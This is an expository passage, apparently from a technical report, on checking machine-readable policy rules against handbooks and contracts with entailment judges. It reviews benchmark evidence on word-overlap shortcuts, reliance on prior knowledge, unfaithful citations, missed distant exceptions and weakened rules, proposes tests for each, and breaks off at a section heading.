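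Classifiers can fail badly on pairs in which the two sentences share many words but the first does not entail the second. In a rerun in *UNMASK* (2026), the classifier BERT-base scored 85% on MultiNLI but about 10% on HANS pairs of this kind, although the second score varied a great deal between training runs. Random guessing would score 50%, because HANS has only two labels. Training designed to counter the reliance on word overlap raised the score on these pairs to 54%.

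The evidence on language models is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 tended to do worse at inference when the premise and hypothesis shared fewer words. Those pairs also tended to be longer, so low word overlap may not be the only cause.

The word-overlap shortcut can lead a judge to accept misstated policy rules. One example is the reversed version of the parental-leave rule: "Employees who are eligible for parental leave are full-time employees who have worked here for more than 12 months." The correct verdict is "not mentioned", but a judge that relies on overlap would accept the sentence because every word comes from section 4. It would also accept "Staff may work from home" when the actual rule is "Staff may work from home if their manager agrees", because the shorter sentence is a complete clause within the rule, although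 dropping the condition grants staff much more.

### What the model already takes to be true

A language model learns a lot about employment, tax and medicine in training, so it may judge a sentence to be supported because it is generally true, even if the text does not support it. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* by replacing premises with random ones that no longer supported the hypotheses. "Entailed" was then always the wrong answer, but the models still gave it, and they did so more often for hypotheses that they rated as true when asked about them separately.

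Deng, Cao and colleagues used a different test in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026). A model judged a claim and named the sentences it relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked the model again, repeating this for up to four rounds. A model that uses only the evidence should switch to "not enough information". On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth. Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% and 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% and 2%. The first-round figures partly reflect other sentences that also supported the claim, so the fourth-round figures are the better guide.

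Training can make a model depend more on the evidence, or much less. Ordinary training on claims with their evidence raised Llama's accuracy from 83% to 96%, but the model kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion of evidence. "Not enough information" had never been the right answer in its training examples. When Deng and colleagues added examples with the evidence removed, accuracy was still 96%, and the model kept only 1% of it after the same deletion. But on climate claims, the added examples lowered accuracy from 84% to 75%.

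A false premise seems to cause less trouble than one that lacks the relevant information. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues had models write sentences from lists of facts about Czech and Slovak life, some of them with names and dates swapped to make them false. Judges then scored how faithful each sentence was to its list. On a five-point scale, the main judge, Kimi K3, gave higher scores than human annotators by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were false, which is a small but real bias towards true statements. By contrast, when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis withheld the evidence for yes/no medical questions, six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance by answering from general knowledge.

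Suppose a translator adds a rule that renders as "Employees on parental leave may return to their jobs when the leave ends." Many countries have similar laws, and most readers would expect the rule. Section 4 contains nothing about it, so the verdict should be "not mentioned". A judge that fills the gap from general knowledge would answer "entailed", and the organisation would adopt a promise that isn't in its handbook.

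### Negation, quantifiers and numbers

Small words can change a verdict. With section 19 as the premise, "Not all staff are eligible for parental leave" is entailed if the organisation has at least one fixed-term employee, but "No staff are eligible for parental leave" is not mentioned. Judging sentences with numbers takes arithmetic as well as matching. Section 4 contains neither 24 nor 6, but it entails that a full-time employee with 24 months' service is eligible and leaves open whether one with 6 months' service is.

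Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds tested these words separately in *In the Mood for Inference* (2025), using Zephyr, an older 7-billion-parameter model. On the negation problems, the model correctly labelled none of the entailments and 16% of the contradictions. When it wrote both sentences as logical formulas before giving a label, it got 60% of the contradictions right but still none of the entailments. On problems with words such as "all" and "some", the same step raised accuracy on contradictions from 4% to 83% but cut accuracy on neutral pairs from 97% to 29%. Writing formulas apparently led the model to infer logical connections that weren't there. In a policy check, this error would mean labelling a statement the policy doesn't mention as supported or contradicted.

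Larger models do much better, but calculation can remain a weak point. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) reports that, on tax law, Gemini 3 Pro answered 95% of entailment questions and 81% of numerical ones correctly, compared with 86% and 41% for GPT-4.1. Gemini had probably seen much of the test in training, since its estimated contamination was about 90%, against 30% for GPT-4.1. It would not have that advantage on a new in-house policy. If a rule depends on a threshold, ordinary code can compare the figure with the threshold once the judge has located both.

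### When people disagree about the verdict

All these tests score verdicts against human labels, and people do not always agree on the label. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski argued in 2019 that such disagreement can reflect real differences in interpretation, and *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) lists similar arguments from 2015 and 2022. The largest body of evidence is ChaosNLI, from 2020. According to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 100 people labelled each ChaosNLI item, and the items include 1,514 from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI. The organisers chose items that looked ambiguous, so the results overstate disagreement in general. On one item reproduced in *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), 68% of people chose entailment and 31% neutral, but a dataset that keeps only the majority label would record it as entailment.

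Some disagreement is error. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) reports that the VariErr project rechecked 500 ChaosNLI items to separate mistakes from genuine variation. In other cases the text is ambiguous, and *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that inference systems should find the source of the ambiguity as well as predict how people will vote.

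Section 4 has an ambiguity of this kind, because "worked here for more than 12 months" can mean either total or continuous service. An employee worked full-time for eight months, left, came back and has now worked for another five. Given a sentence that grants this employee the leave, a reader who adds the two periods together answers "entailed", while a reader who assumes that service must be continuous answers "not mentioned".

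A formula has to commit to one reading of an ambiguous sentence, and a vote among annotators cannot establish which reading the employer meant. A prompt can therefore offer a fourth answer, "ambiguous", and ask the model to state both readings so that the policy's owner can choose between them. A classifier's probabilities are no substitute for this answer. A score of 0.68 for "entailed" does not mean that 68% of readers would agree, unless someone has checked the classifier against counts of real readers.

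### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Reviewers tend to trust a verdict that comes with a sensible quotation, even though the model may not have used the quotation to reach it. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also used the passage to reach it. Deng and colleagues show the difference with deletion experiments. In one case, they removed the sentence that Llama had cited, and the model kept its verdict but cited another sentence that did not support it.

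A model can also cite the right sources and still answer incorrectly, as a 3-billion-parameter model often did in *ProvenAI* (2026). It scored 72% for citing the right sources and 54% for answering correctly. Accuracy also doesn't indicate whether a model's answers depend on its reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) inserted faulty reasoning into models' work to see whether their answers followed it. Across models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and this kind of faithfulness was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

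The passages that models quote also differ from those that people choose. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked models to mark the parts of Wikipedia articles that were relevant to a query. In one set-up, human assessors had also marked about 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini marked, and the model found 72% of the text they had marked. In one collection, Llama 3.1 8B marked more than half of the article in 81% of cases. Relevance is a looser notion than entailment, but a model that quotes half a handbook section has not identified the words that determine whether the section supports the sentence.

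*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether language models' reasons for a verdict follow irrelevant cues. Five small models judged pairs of equivalent summaries with false authorship labels. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the texts were the same. Making the models reason through a list of criteria first hardly helped. When they had to collect quotations before giving any verdict, and then score the summaries from those quotations alone, they changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts. They also declared more ties this way, which may account for part of the improvement.

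### Controls for a judge

A program can also use the quotation to test whether the judge relied on the premise. After the judge answers "entailed", the program deletes the quoted words from the premise and asks the judge again. If the answer is still "entailed", either other words in the premise also support the sentence or the judge did not need the premise. A simpler test is to give the judge an empty premise, for which the only correct answer is "not mentioned".

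Changing the facts tests whether the judge bases its verdict on the text. If someone changes 12 months to 30 in section 4 but leaves 13 in the rendered sentence, the verdict should change from "entailed" to "not mentioned". It should change back when the 13 becomes 31. Replacing "parental leave" in both texts with an invented benefit, such as "Marlow leave", keeps the model from using much of what it knows about the subject. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related technique that swaps the names in a premise to make several versions the model accepts as true, then pools the verdicts. The technique improved accuracy and reduced the influence of prior belief.

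Adding a second judge can make results worse. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues accepted "support" or "contradict" only when the classifier and the language model agreed, and otherwise recorded "not enough evidence". Every combination scored lower than its language model alone, with Qwen3 falling from 0.79 to 0.74, because the weak classifier often overturned correct verdicts. Their score treats all errors alike, so an organisation that fears false acceptances more than false rejections might still want to require agreement. It would do better to send disagreements to a person than to label them "not enough evidence". Agreement is weaker evidence when the judges make the same errors as the rule writer, which may happen when they are models from the same family.

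The choice of judge should be tested on human-labelled examples. Kochelka and colleagues tuned their prompt on 540 cases and then tested it on 108 new ones. Agreement with people, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, stayed at 0.71 for Kimi K3 but fell from 0.56 to 0.35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model they had used to tune the prompt. On the same sentences, the measured penalty for false facts was also three to four times as large with DeepSeek as the judge as with Kimi. For a policy check, the test examples should include prohibitions, reversed rules and plausible rules that the handbook never mentions, since an ordinary sample may contain few of them.

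## Judging against a long document

In a long document, the clause that supports a rule is often far from the clause that limits it. In the invented staff handbook, section 4 grants parental leave, and section 19, which might come forty pages later, excludes fixed-term staff from it. The verdict therefore depends on which passages the judge reads and whether it reads them together.

The table shows the correct verdict for two versions of the parental-leave rule. The repaired version has a third condition, that the employee is not on a fixed-term contract.

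| Premise | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4 only | entailed | entailed |
| Section 19 only | contradicted | not mentioned |
| Both sections | contradicted | entailed |

Section 4 supports both the faulty original rule and the repaired one, because anyone who meets the repaired rule's three conditions also meets the original's two. Even a perfect judge could not tell them apart by reading section 4 alone. Section 19 contradicts the original rule, but the conflict is easy to miss because the section mentions neither working hours nor length of service. The judge has to work out that someone on a fixed-term contract may work full-time and stay for more than a year.

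Definitions and cross-references cause similar problems. Suppose section 2 defines full-time employees as staff who work at least 35 hours a week. Leaving section 19 aside, sections 2 and 4 together entail a rule that grants the leave to anyone who works 35 hours a week and has 13 complete months of service, but neither section entails it alone. Suppose also that section 22 reads, "Section 4 does not apply during a career break." This clause limits the parental-leave rule without containing the words "parental leave".

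A check against a long document usually has one of three designs. The judge can compare the rendered sentence with each passage separately, and a formula then combines the scores. The judge can read only the passages that a search program selects as relevant. Or the judge can read the whole document in one prompt.

### Splitting the document and combining the scores

Splitting the document suited the early classifiers, which could process only short inputs. Many were built on BERT, a language model that takes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about a page of text.

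In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) used splitting to check whether summaries agreed with their source documents. Inference classifiers had done poorly at this before, which the researchers attributed to training them on pairs of sentences but applying them to whole documents. They instead split the documents into sentences, scored sentence pairs and combined the scores. This gave a balanced accuracy of 74.4% over six datasets, five percentage points better than previous work. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

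The simplest way to combine the scores is to keep the highest one:

s(h) = max over passages c of P(entailed | c, h)

Here h is the rendered sentence, c is a passage, and P(entailed | c, h) is the probability the classifier assigns to "entailed" when c is the premise. The sentence passes if s(h) is above a threshold, such as 0.9.

For the original parental-leave rule, section 4 might score 0.94, section 19 might score 0.02, and the rest of the handbook might score close to zero. The maximum is 0.94, so the faulty rule passes. Section 19's low score has no effect because it cannot lower the maximum. Rules with missing exceptions therefore pass under this formula.

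It also rejects correct rules whose support is spread over several passages. For the rule about 35 hours a week, sections 2 and 4 might score 0.2 each, so the maximum is 0.2, although anyone who read both sections together would accept the rule.

A longer document also gives an unsupported rule more chances to pass. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a high entailment score to 0.5% of unrelated passages, and its errors are independent. A rule with no basis in a 50-passage handbook then has a 22% chance of getting a high score from at least one passage.

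### Searching for contradictions

The obvious remedy for missing exceptions is to look for passages that conflict with the sentence:

t(h) = max over passages c of P(contradicted | c, h)

The sentence now passes only if s(h) is high and t(h) is low. If section 19 gets a contradiction score of 0.81, the check correctly flags the original rule.

But the search gives the judge one opportunity per passage to raise a false alarm. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of harmless passages. For a correct rule and 50 independent passages, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

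1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

So the check would flag about 64% of correct rules. Reducing this to below 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per passage.

In practice, a judge's errors are partly correlated. A judge that misreads an odd phrase in the rendered sentence may misread it against many passages, so false alarms can cluster on a few rules and leave others with none. This clustering doesn't change the average. With fifty passages and a 2% false alarm rate per passage, each rule produces one false alarm on average, so an organisation with 300 rules should expect about 300 of them.

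It is better to recheck a rule after an alarm than to treat the alarm as a verdict. The program combines the supporting passage and the suspicious passage into one premise and runs the judge again. If the passages are sections 4 and 19, the judge now has the text it needs to recognise the exception. If the suspicious passage is about holiday pay, the second verdict should clear the rule. This step takes little compute because it involves only a few passages per rule.

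It would also help to know which misread passages could change a decision. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, describe an application that requires both residency and employment. Misreading the evidence of residency can reverse the decision if the applicant has a job, but not if the applicant is unemployed, because the application then fails either way. They trained a model to recognise evidence that could reverse a decision, using cases adapted from contract review and eligibility questions. It was right 68% of the time, which was better than six other methods but too unreliable for a reviewer to skip the evidence it labels harmless.

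### Exceptions in real contracts

The main dataset for inference over whole documents is *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), which contains 607 non-disclosure agreements. Annotators compared each contract with the same 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination", and labelled each hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences or list items that served as evidence. The average contract has 78 sentences and list items and about 2,250 tokens, and 86% of the contracts exceed BERT's input limit.

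Exceptions are common in these contracts. A typical clause forbids the recipient to disclose information to anyone "except its employees or partners", which permits some of the disclosures that the clause at first seems to prohibit. An exception in the same passage as the rule it qualifies affected 12% of the contract and hypothesis pairs that Koreeda and Manning examined. In another 7%, the exception was elsewhere in the contract, sometimes pages away. Still, 44% of the contracts had at least one distant exception that affected a hypothesis.

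Most non-disclosure agreements are similar, so a program can often score well by giving the usual answer for each hypothesis. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the less common answer was correct. Their best model got 77% of these right when there was no exception in the same passage and 40% when there was. For distant exceptions, its accuracy fell from 72% to zero. The zero probably reflects only a handful of contracts, since just 6% of the pairs with a distant exception had the less common answer. Still, one would expect this result from a program that finds the general statement and misses the exception.

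The evidence was in separate places for 28% of the pairs. The first relevant passage was no harder to find in these pairs, but finding all of them could take more reading. When the model was given little text around each passage, a reader following its ranking had to read an average of 4.9 passages to find all the evidence if it was in separate places, compared with 4.3 if it was in one place.

Definitions caused less trouble than the researchers expected. In their example, a contract gives access only to the recipient's "Representatives", and a separate definition extends that word to outside advisers. The definition determines whether the contract permits sharing with third parties. The model was no less accurate on pairs that involved such definitions. However, the correct answer in all of those pairs was the usual one, so a model that ignored the definitions could have done equally well.

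Koreeda and Manning's model, Span NLI BERT, does not use the maximum rule. It reads a contract in overlapping windows and takes a weighted average of their verdicts:

P(label) = Σ w_m P_m(label) / Σ w_m

P_m(label) is the model's probability for a label based on window m, and w_m is its average probability that a passage in that window is evidence. Windows full of irrelevant text therefore have little effect on the result.

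Averaging handles scattered hints better than taking the maximum does, but it weighs clauses against each other. In a handbook, one valid exception overrides the general clause, no matter how many passages repeat the general clause. Suppose the window with section 4 has weight 0.6 and gives "entailed" a probability of 0.95, while the window with section 19 has weight 0.4 and gives it 0.10. The weighted average for "entailed" is 0.61, so the faulty rule passes.

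In a further experiment, the researchers gave a model only the evidence that people had marked and asked it to choose between "entailed" and "contradicted". Its F1 score on contradictions rose from 0.49 to between 0.62 and 0.66, depending on the model's size. F1 combines the share of contradictions found with the share of reported contradictions that are real, and a perfect score is 1. Better selection of passages would therefore remove many errors, though not all.

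### Retrieving the relevant passages

In a retrieval design, a search program ranks the passages by their relevance to the rendered sentence and keeps the best few, perhaps ten. The judge then reads them together, so it can combine section 2 with section 4 or weigh section 19 against section 4. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) recommended a similar step, called retrieve-and-classify, when the premise is too long for a classifier.

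The search is the weak point. A program that matches words would find sections 4 and 19, because both contain "eligible for parental leave". It would probably miss section 22, which refers to section 4 only by number, and it could miss an exclusion such as "Staff on fixed-term contracts receive only the benefits listed in Schedule B". Programs that compare meanings instead of words do better with paraphrases, but they cannot determine from that sentence what Schedule B leaves out.

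Statutes have the same problem, and an annual competition called COLIEE tests programs on it. One task uses statements from the Japanese bar examination. For each statement, a program has to find the relevant articles among the 725 in the competition's version of the Civil Code and decide whether they support the statement.

*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes a program that follows cross-references between articles. It first retrieves ten articles by matching pairs of Japanese characters, then adds any articles those ten cite, which typically brings the total to between 11 and 17. The second step can recover an article that shares no wording with the statement. Across the group's three entries, retrieval found 94% to 98% of the relevant articles.

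The group's best entry in the competition nevertheless answered only 65 of the 82 questions correctly (79.3%). It answered yes 51 times, although the right answer was yes for only 41 questions. After the competition, the researchers gave the same retrieved articles to a larger model, Qwen3-235B, with a prompt that set out the steps of legal reasoning. It answered 75 correctly (91.5%). Because so much of the relevant text had already been retrieved, most of the remaining errors came from judging it.

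Extra articles can also reduce accuracy. A group of nine models that voted using the same retrieved articles scored 86.6%, and the researchers blame irrelevant articles for misleading the weaker models. In a separate task, where the organisers supplied exactly the right articles, a related ensemble from the same group won with 96.3%. Careful retrieval can come close to that score. The winning team in the combined task, whose methods are described in Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026), *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, reached 95.1%, one fewer correct answer. The team ranked articles by meaning, reranked them with a second model and gave the judge worked examples.

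Following citations forward, as Alshehri and colleagues did, works when the supporting clause cites the exception. Drafters often put the citation in the exception instead, as in section 22, which cites section 4 but isn't mentioned there. For a handbook, the program should therefore also add every passage that cites one it has already retrieved, and every definition of a word those passages use. Sections 4 and 19 don't cite each other, so only a search on the subject will find section 19.

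The judge also needs to see amendments. *Structure and Lineage Evidence for Vietnamese Statutory Article Retrieval on DRiLL* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a question about the paperwork for a regional product award. The original article asks for one set of documents, and a later amendment changes both the number of sets and how to submit them. A judge that received only the original article would approve an outdated rule. The new retrieval method recovered the amendment in four of five runs, while the comparison method missed it. On another question, the new method dropped an amendment in two of five runs.

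Results also depend on how many passages the model is told to return. In another COLIEE task, programs had to find which paragraphs of an earlier court case supported a decision. Alshehri and colleagues had told their models to choose one paragraph, because one was usually enough in their development data. The test cases had almost three supporting paragraphs on average. Allowing several paragraphs, with no other change to the system, raised F1 from 0.34 to 0.56, above the best official entry at 0.49. A policy judge should likewise be told to return every clause that supports or limits the rule, because if it is asked for "the relevant clause", it may stop at section 4.

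### The whole document in one prompt

Many current language models can process an entire handbook at once, so no search program has to select the relevant sections. The prompt contains the whole document, the rendered sentence and the definitions of the three labels. Before giving a verdict, the model should list every clause that supports the sentence, limits it or defines one of its terms.

*Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested this design on ContractNLI with ten open models, which an organisation can run on its own computers without sending confidential documents elsewhere. None of the models had been trained on the dataset. The best, Gemma 4 26B, labelled 81.2% of the pairs correctly, and the smallest Ministral model labelled 57.5% correctly. A retrained copy of Span NLI BERT reached 86.9%.

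The models did worst on contradictions, where Gemma's F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.81 on entailments, and Span NLI BERT's was 0.36. These scores are low partly because each of the 17 hypotheses counts equally and contracts rarely contradict some of them. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, counted all contradictions together and found that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 recognised 76% of them. In Baratov and colleagues' tests, the same model had an F1 of 0.33 on contradictions.

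A model's own probabilities did not reliably signal its errors. Baratov and colleagues tested whether models assigned lower probabilities to their wrong labels than to their right ones. The difference was reliable for all three labels in only two of the ten models, both small. For Gemma 4 26B, it was not reliable for any label. An organisation that sends only low-probability verdicts to a human reviewer could therefore miss many mistakes.

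Larger commercial models do only slightly better. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models the full text of each of the 123 test contracts and asked for all 17 labels at once.

| System | Trained on ContractNLI? | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | yes | 89.6% | Nayakanti and colleagues |
| Span NLI BERT | yes | 86.9% | Baratov and colleagues |
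| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 83.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | no | 82.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no | 82.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | 81.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 26B | no | 81.2% | Baratov and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 9B | no | 74.7% | Nayakanti and colleagues |
| Usual answer for each hypothesis | contract not read | 65.9% | Nayakanti and colleagues |

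A small trained model beats much larger untrained ones. Nayakanti and colleagues trained theirs only on past verdicts, without any marked evidence. The test uses the same 17 hypotheses as the training data, so training can teach a model how these particular annotators decide borderline cases. In one contract, for example, the recipient promises to use the information only as the agreement allows. The annotators chose "not mentioned" for the hypothesis that the agreement grants no right to the information, but a reasonable reader might think the promise contradicts it. A policy check constantly judges new sentences, so the results for untrained models are probably the better guide to how it will perform, though some of their "errors" may be disagreements about labelling.

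Repeating the question does little to improve accuracy. For 93 of the contracts, Zhang and colleagues chose one hypothesis and asked four systems about it twelve times, in four formats. A majority vote of three answers changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, because many wrong answers were the same every time. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times for 76 hypotheses, and 70 of those answers were right, so a unanimous answer is good evidence that it is right, but not proof. Among the three language models, the most common persistent mistake was answering "entailed" when the annotators had chosen "not mentioned". In a policy check, this mistake would let an unsupported rule through.

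The long document makes up most of the prompt, so it is cheaper to ask about many rules at once, but this can affect the answers. When Zhang and colleagues moved a hypothesis from first to last in the requested list of 17 labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost twelve correct answers out of 90 and gained two. Most other models changed less, and some of the changes could be ordinary variation between runs. An organisation can test its own judge by asking about a few rules separately and comparing the answers with those from the combined prompt.

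A model can reach the right verdict and still misquote the contract. Nayakanti and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the four untrained models they tested, at 80.8%, but only 48.7% of its answers copied every quotation exactly. Gemma 4 31B was slightly less accurate, but 77.5% of its answers copied every quotation exactly. Most inexact quotations may still come from the contract. Only three or four quotations from each version of Qwen3.5, before and after training, had no recognisable match in it. A program that checks quotations should therefore allow for small differences in spacing and punctuation before it rejects a verdict.

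Incomplete quotations are a bigger concern for exceptions. People had marked about two passages per hypothesis, whereas Qwen3.5 quoted between 1.1 and 1.2. After training, it still found only about 42% of the marked passages, although 88% of what it quoted was relevant. Some of the missing passages repeated the same point, but a reviewer who sees one accurate quotation from section 4 can't tell whether the model also took section 19 into account.

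Unusual clauses may be harder for models than long documents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, and asked six models to choose its correct content. All six were right on 87 contracts, and accuracy was unrelated to the contract's length or the hidden clause's position. But accuracy was only 59.8% when the clause departed from what such contracts normally say. Predicting a hidden clause is harder than reading a visible one, so this figure does not apply directly to an entailment check. It still suggests that models rely on what is typical, and an exception like section 19 is often the least typical part of a policy.

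### Documents longer than a contract

ContractNLI provides little evidence about very long documents, because its longest contracts have only about 12,000 tokens. A hundred-page handbook with 500 words per page would have around 65,000 tokens. Baratov and colleagues looked for a legal inference dataset with longer documents and found none. Zhang and colleagues studied contracts of about 230 to 6,300 words and found no common decline in the language models' performance as contracts got longer.

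Evidence on longer texts comes from general reading tests. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 tasks in English and Chinese, with texts from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Most leading models did worse as the text grew, but Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, scoring 74.5 out of 100 on the shortest texts and 71.8 on the longest. The length a model accepts is a poor guide to how well it performs. MiniMax-Text-01, which accepts 4 million tokens, scored 45 overall, below many models with a limit of 128,000.

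For the best models, the type of task mattered more than the length of the text. Leading models scored 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that needed evidence from across the whole text than on tasks that depended on one part of it. Average scores were lowest, below 49, for finding contradictions, errors or breaches of a rule, and for keeping track of facts over a long conversation. Looking for an exception in a handbook is similar work, but the tasks differ, and some would be hard in a short text too. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably score higher.

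An organisation can measure the effect on its own handbook. A tester takes a rule that passes the check and inserts an exception to it directly after the supporting clause. The verdict should change to "contradicted". The tester then moves the exception fifty pages away, and finally rewrites it to refer to the rule only by section number, as section 22 does. If the verdict reverts to "entailed" when the exception moves, the judge is not connecting distant clauses. The organisation should then run a separate search for exceptions and give the judge the results next to the supporting clause. If the verdict reverts only after the rewriting, the judge is missing the cross-reference, and it may be enough to have a program copy the text of section 4 beside every mention of it.

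## Rules that are too weak or missing

Even a judge that reads every clause of a handbook correctly will accept a rule that grants less than the handbook does, because the entailment check only tests whether the rule follows from the handbook. If a rule follows, so does any weaker version of it.

### Why weakened rules pass

A rule R′ is weaker than a rule R if R entails R′ but R′ does not entail R. With D as the source document:

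if D entails R, and R entails R′, then D entails R′

R is true whenever D is, and R′ is true whenever R is, so R′ is true whenever D is. The looser definition from Korman and colleagues gives the same result here. A reader who is justified in thinking that everyone with more than 12 months' service gets leave is also justified in thinking that everyone with more than 24 months does.

The extreme case is a tautology, a formula that is true in every situation. `(=> eligibleForParentalLeave eligibleForParentalLeave)` means that anyone eligible for parental leave is eligible for parental leave. Every document entails it, so it passes the check. A rule with an impossible condition, such as service of more than 24 months and less than 6, also passes, because it never applies. A solver can find both kinds from the formulas alone. AWS runs this sort of analysis on policies in Cedar, its access-control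 language, to find those that grant or deny everything or contain impossible conditions.

A solver would find nothing odd about a rule that is sensible but too narrow. Suppose the translator writes 24 in place of 12 in the repaired parental-leave rule:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 24) (not isFixedTerm)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The rendered sentence is "If an employee works full-time, has completed at least 25 months of continuous employment and is not on a fixed-term contract, then that employee is eligible for parental leave." Everyone in this group has more than 12 months' service, so section 4 grants them leave, and section 19 does not exclude them. The correct verdict is "entailed", and a better judge or a more careful rendering would not change it. If the translator had written 6 months instead of 25, the correct verdict would be "not mentioned". The check can detect a threshold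 that is too low but not one that is too high.

When a rule is a ban, the check misses errors that make it too lenient. If a handbook forbids gifts worth more than £50, it also forbids gifts worth more than £500. A rule that uses the £500 limit therefore passes, but software that enforces only that rule allows a £200 gift.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small weakening of this kind. The example requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule permits only refunds below $500. AWS's English explanation correctly states the rule's limit as "less than $500". A judge would probably approve that sentence, since anyone who may refund up to $500 may refund less, yet the software would block a refund of exactly $500.

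A rule can also state a fact but omit the duty attached to it. Habib and colleagues added five simple checks to their access-control system that use no language model, partly to find duties that the translator had recorded only as statements that one thing contains another.

### Defaults and priorities

The harm from the 24-month rule depends on what the software does when no rule applies. AWS's chatbot-checking service treats eligibility as undetermined. Suppose a full-time, permanent employee has worked for 18 months. Under the 12-month rule, the service labels the answer "You are eligible" VALID, which AWS defines as proved by the rules. Under the 24-month rule, it labels the same answer SATISFIABLE, because the answer could be true or false. The label for the wrong answer, "You are not eligible", changes from INVALID to SATISFIABLE, so the service no longer identifies it as an error.

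Other systems deny any request that no rule permits. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. In such a system, full-time permanent staff with 13 to 24 complete months of service lose their leave, even though every rule follows from the handbook.

The Datalog system from Palumbo and colleagues blocks an action if the rules produce a denial, even if another rule allows it. If the rules produce only a permission, the action goes ahead. If they produce neither, the system applies whichever default the organisation has chosen. The table shows the effect of a rule that covers too few cases, assuming no similar rule fills the gap.

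| Weakened rule | Default is to deny | Default is to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The system blocks actions that the policy permits. | No effect |
| Ban | The system allows a banned action if some permission covers it. | The system allows the banned action. |

Checking one rule at a time misses the default, because no rule states it. It also misses priorities, so it can reject a correct rule. Suppose section 4 is translated as a Datalog permission and section 19 as a Datalog denial. The denial takes priority, so the software gives the right answer for fixed-term staff. But a judge with the whole handbook would mark the permission "contradicted", because its sentence has no exception. In AWS's service, the same two rules really would conflict. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, all rules apply at once and none can override another, so the policy's author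 has to write each exception into a rule's conditions.

An organisation can also write its default as a sentence, such as "An employee is not eligible unless a rule makes them eligible", and check it against the handbook. Many handbooks don't address this, so the verdict would be "not mentioned" and the policy's owner would have to decide.

It also helps to run the complete rule set on invented employees with 12, 13, 24 and 25 months' service. The employee with 13 months would expose the 24-month threshold. If the software reads a test case correctly but returns an unexpected result, AWS's *address failed automated reasoning tests* advises looking for the fault in the rules.

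### Testing in the other direction

The reverse test starts from the document. Someone splits it into atomic statements, each making a single claim, and a judge decides whether the rules, taken together, express each statement. The rules are now the premise and the statement is the hypothesis:

coverage = statements that the rules entail / all statements

A quicker version counts a statement as covered if at least one rule cites it as a source. The two versions can give very different results. Suppose sections 4 and 19 yield two statements: full-time staff with more than 12 months' service are eligible unless they are on fixed-term contracts, and fixed-term staff are not eligible. Each set of rules below cites both sections.

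| Rules | Statements cited | Statements entailed |
|---|---|---|
| 24-month rule | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 12-month rule with the fixed-term exception | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| The same 12-month rule, plus a rule that fixed-term staff are not eligible | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The middle set falls short because its one rule neither grants nor denies leave to fixed-term staff. In a system that denies by default, the default is what denies them leave, so the judge's premise needs to include it. The table leaves out incomplete months, which section 4 counts but `tenureMonths` does not.

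Real translations show a similar gap between citing a passage and expressing it. *Executable Governance for AI* reports coverage by citation for passages that people had marked as containing rules in four policy documents, ranging from 55% for articles of the EU's AI Act to 76% for the US health privacy rule. In another experiment, GPT-5-mini with a repair step reached 94%, but the conditions in its rules scored only 0.43 for similarity to the human-written ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Differences in wording probably explain some of the low score, but high coverage by citation doesn't guarantee that the conditions are right.

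### Amazon's fidelity report

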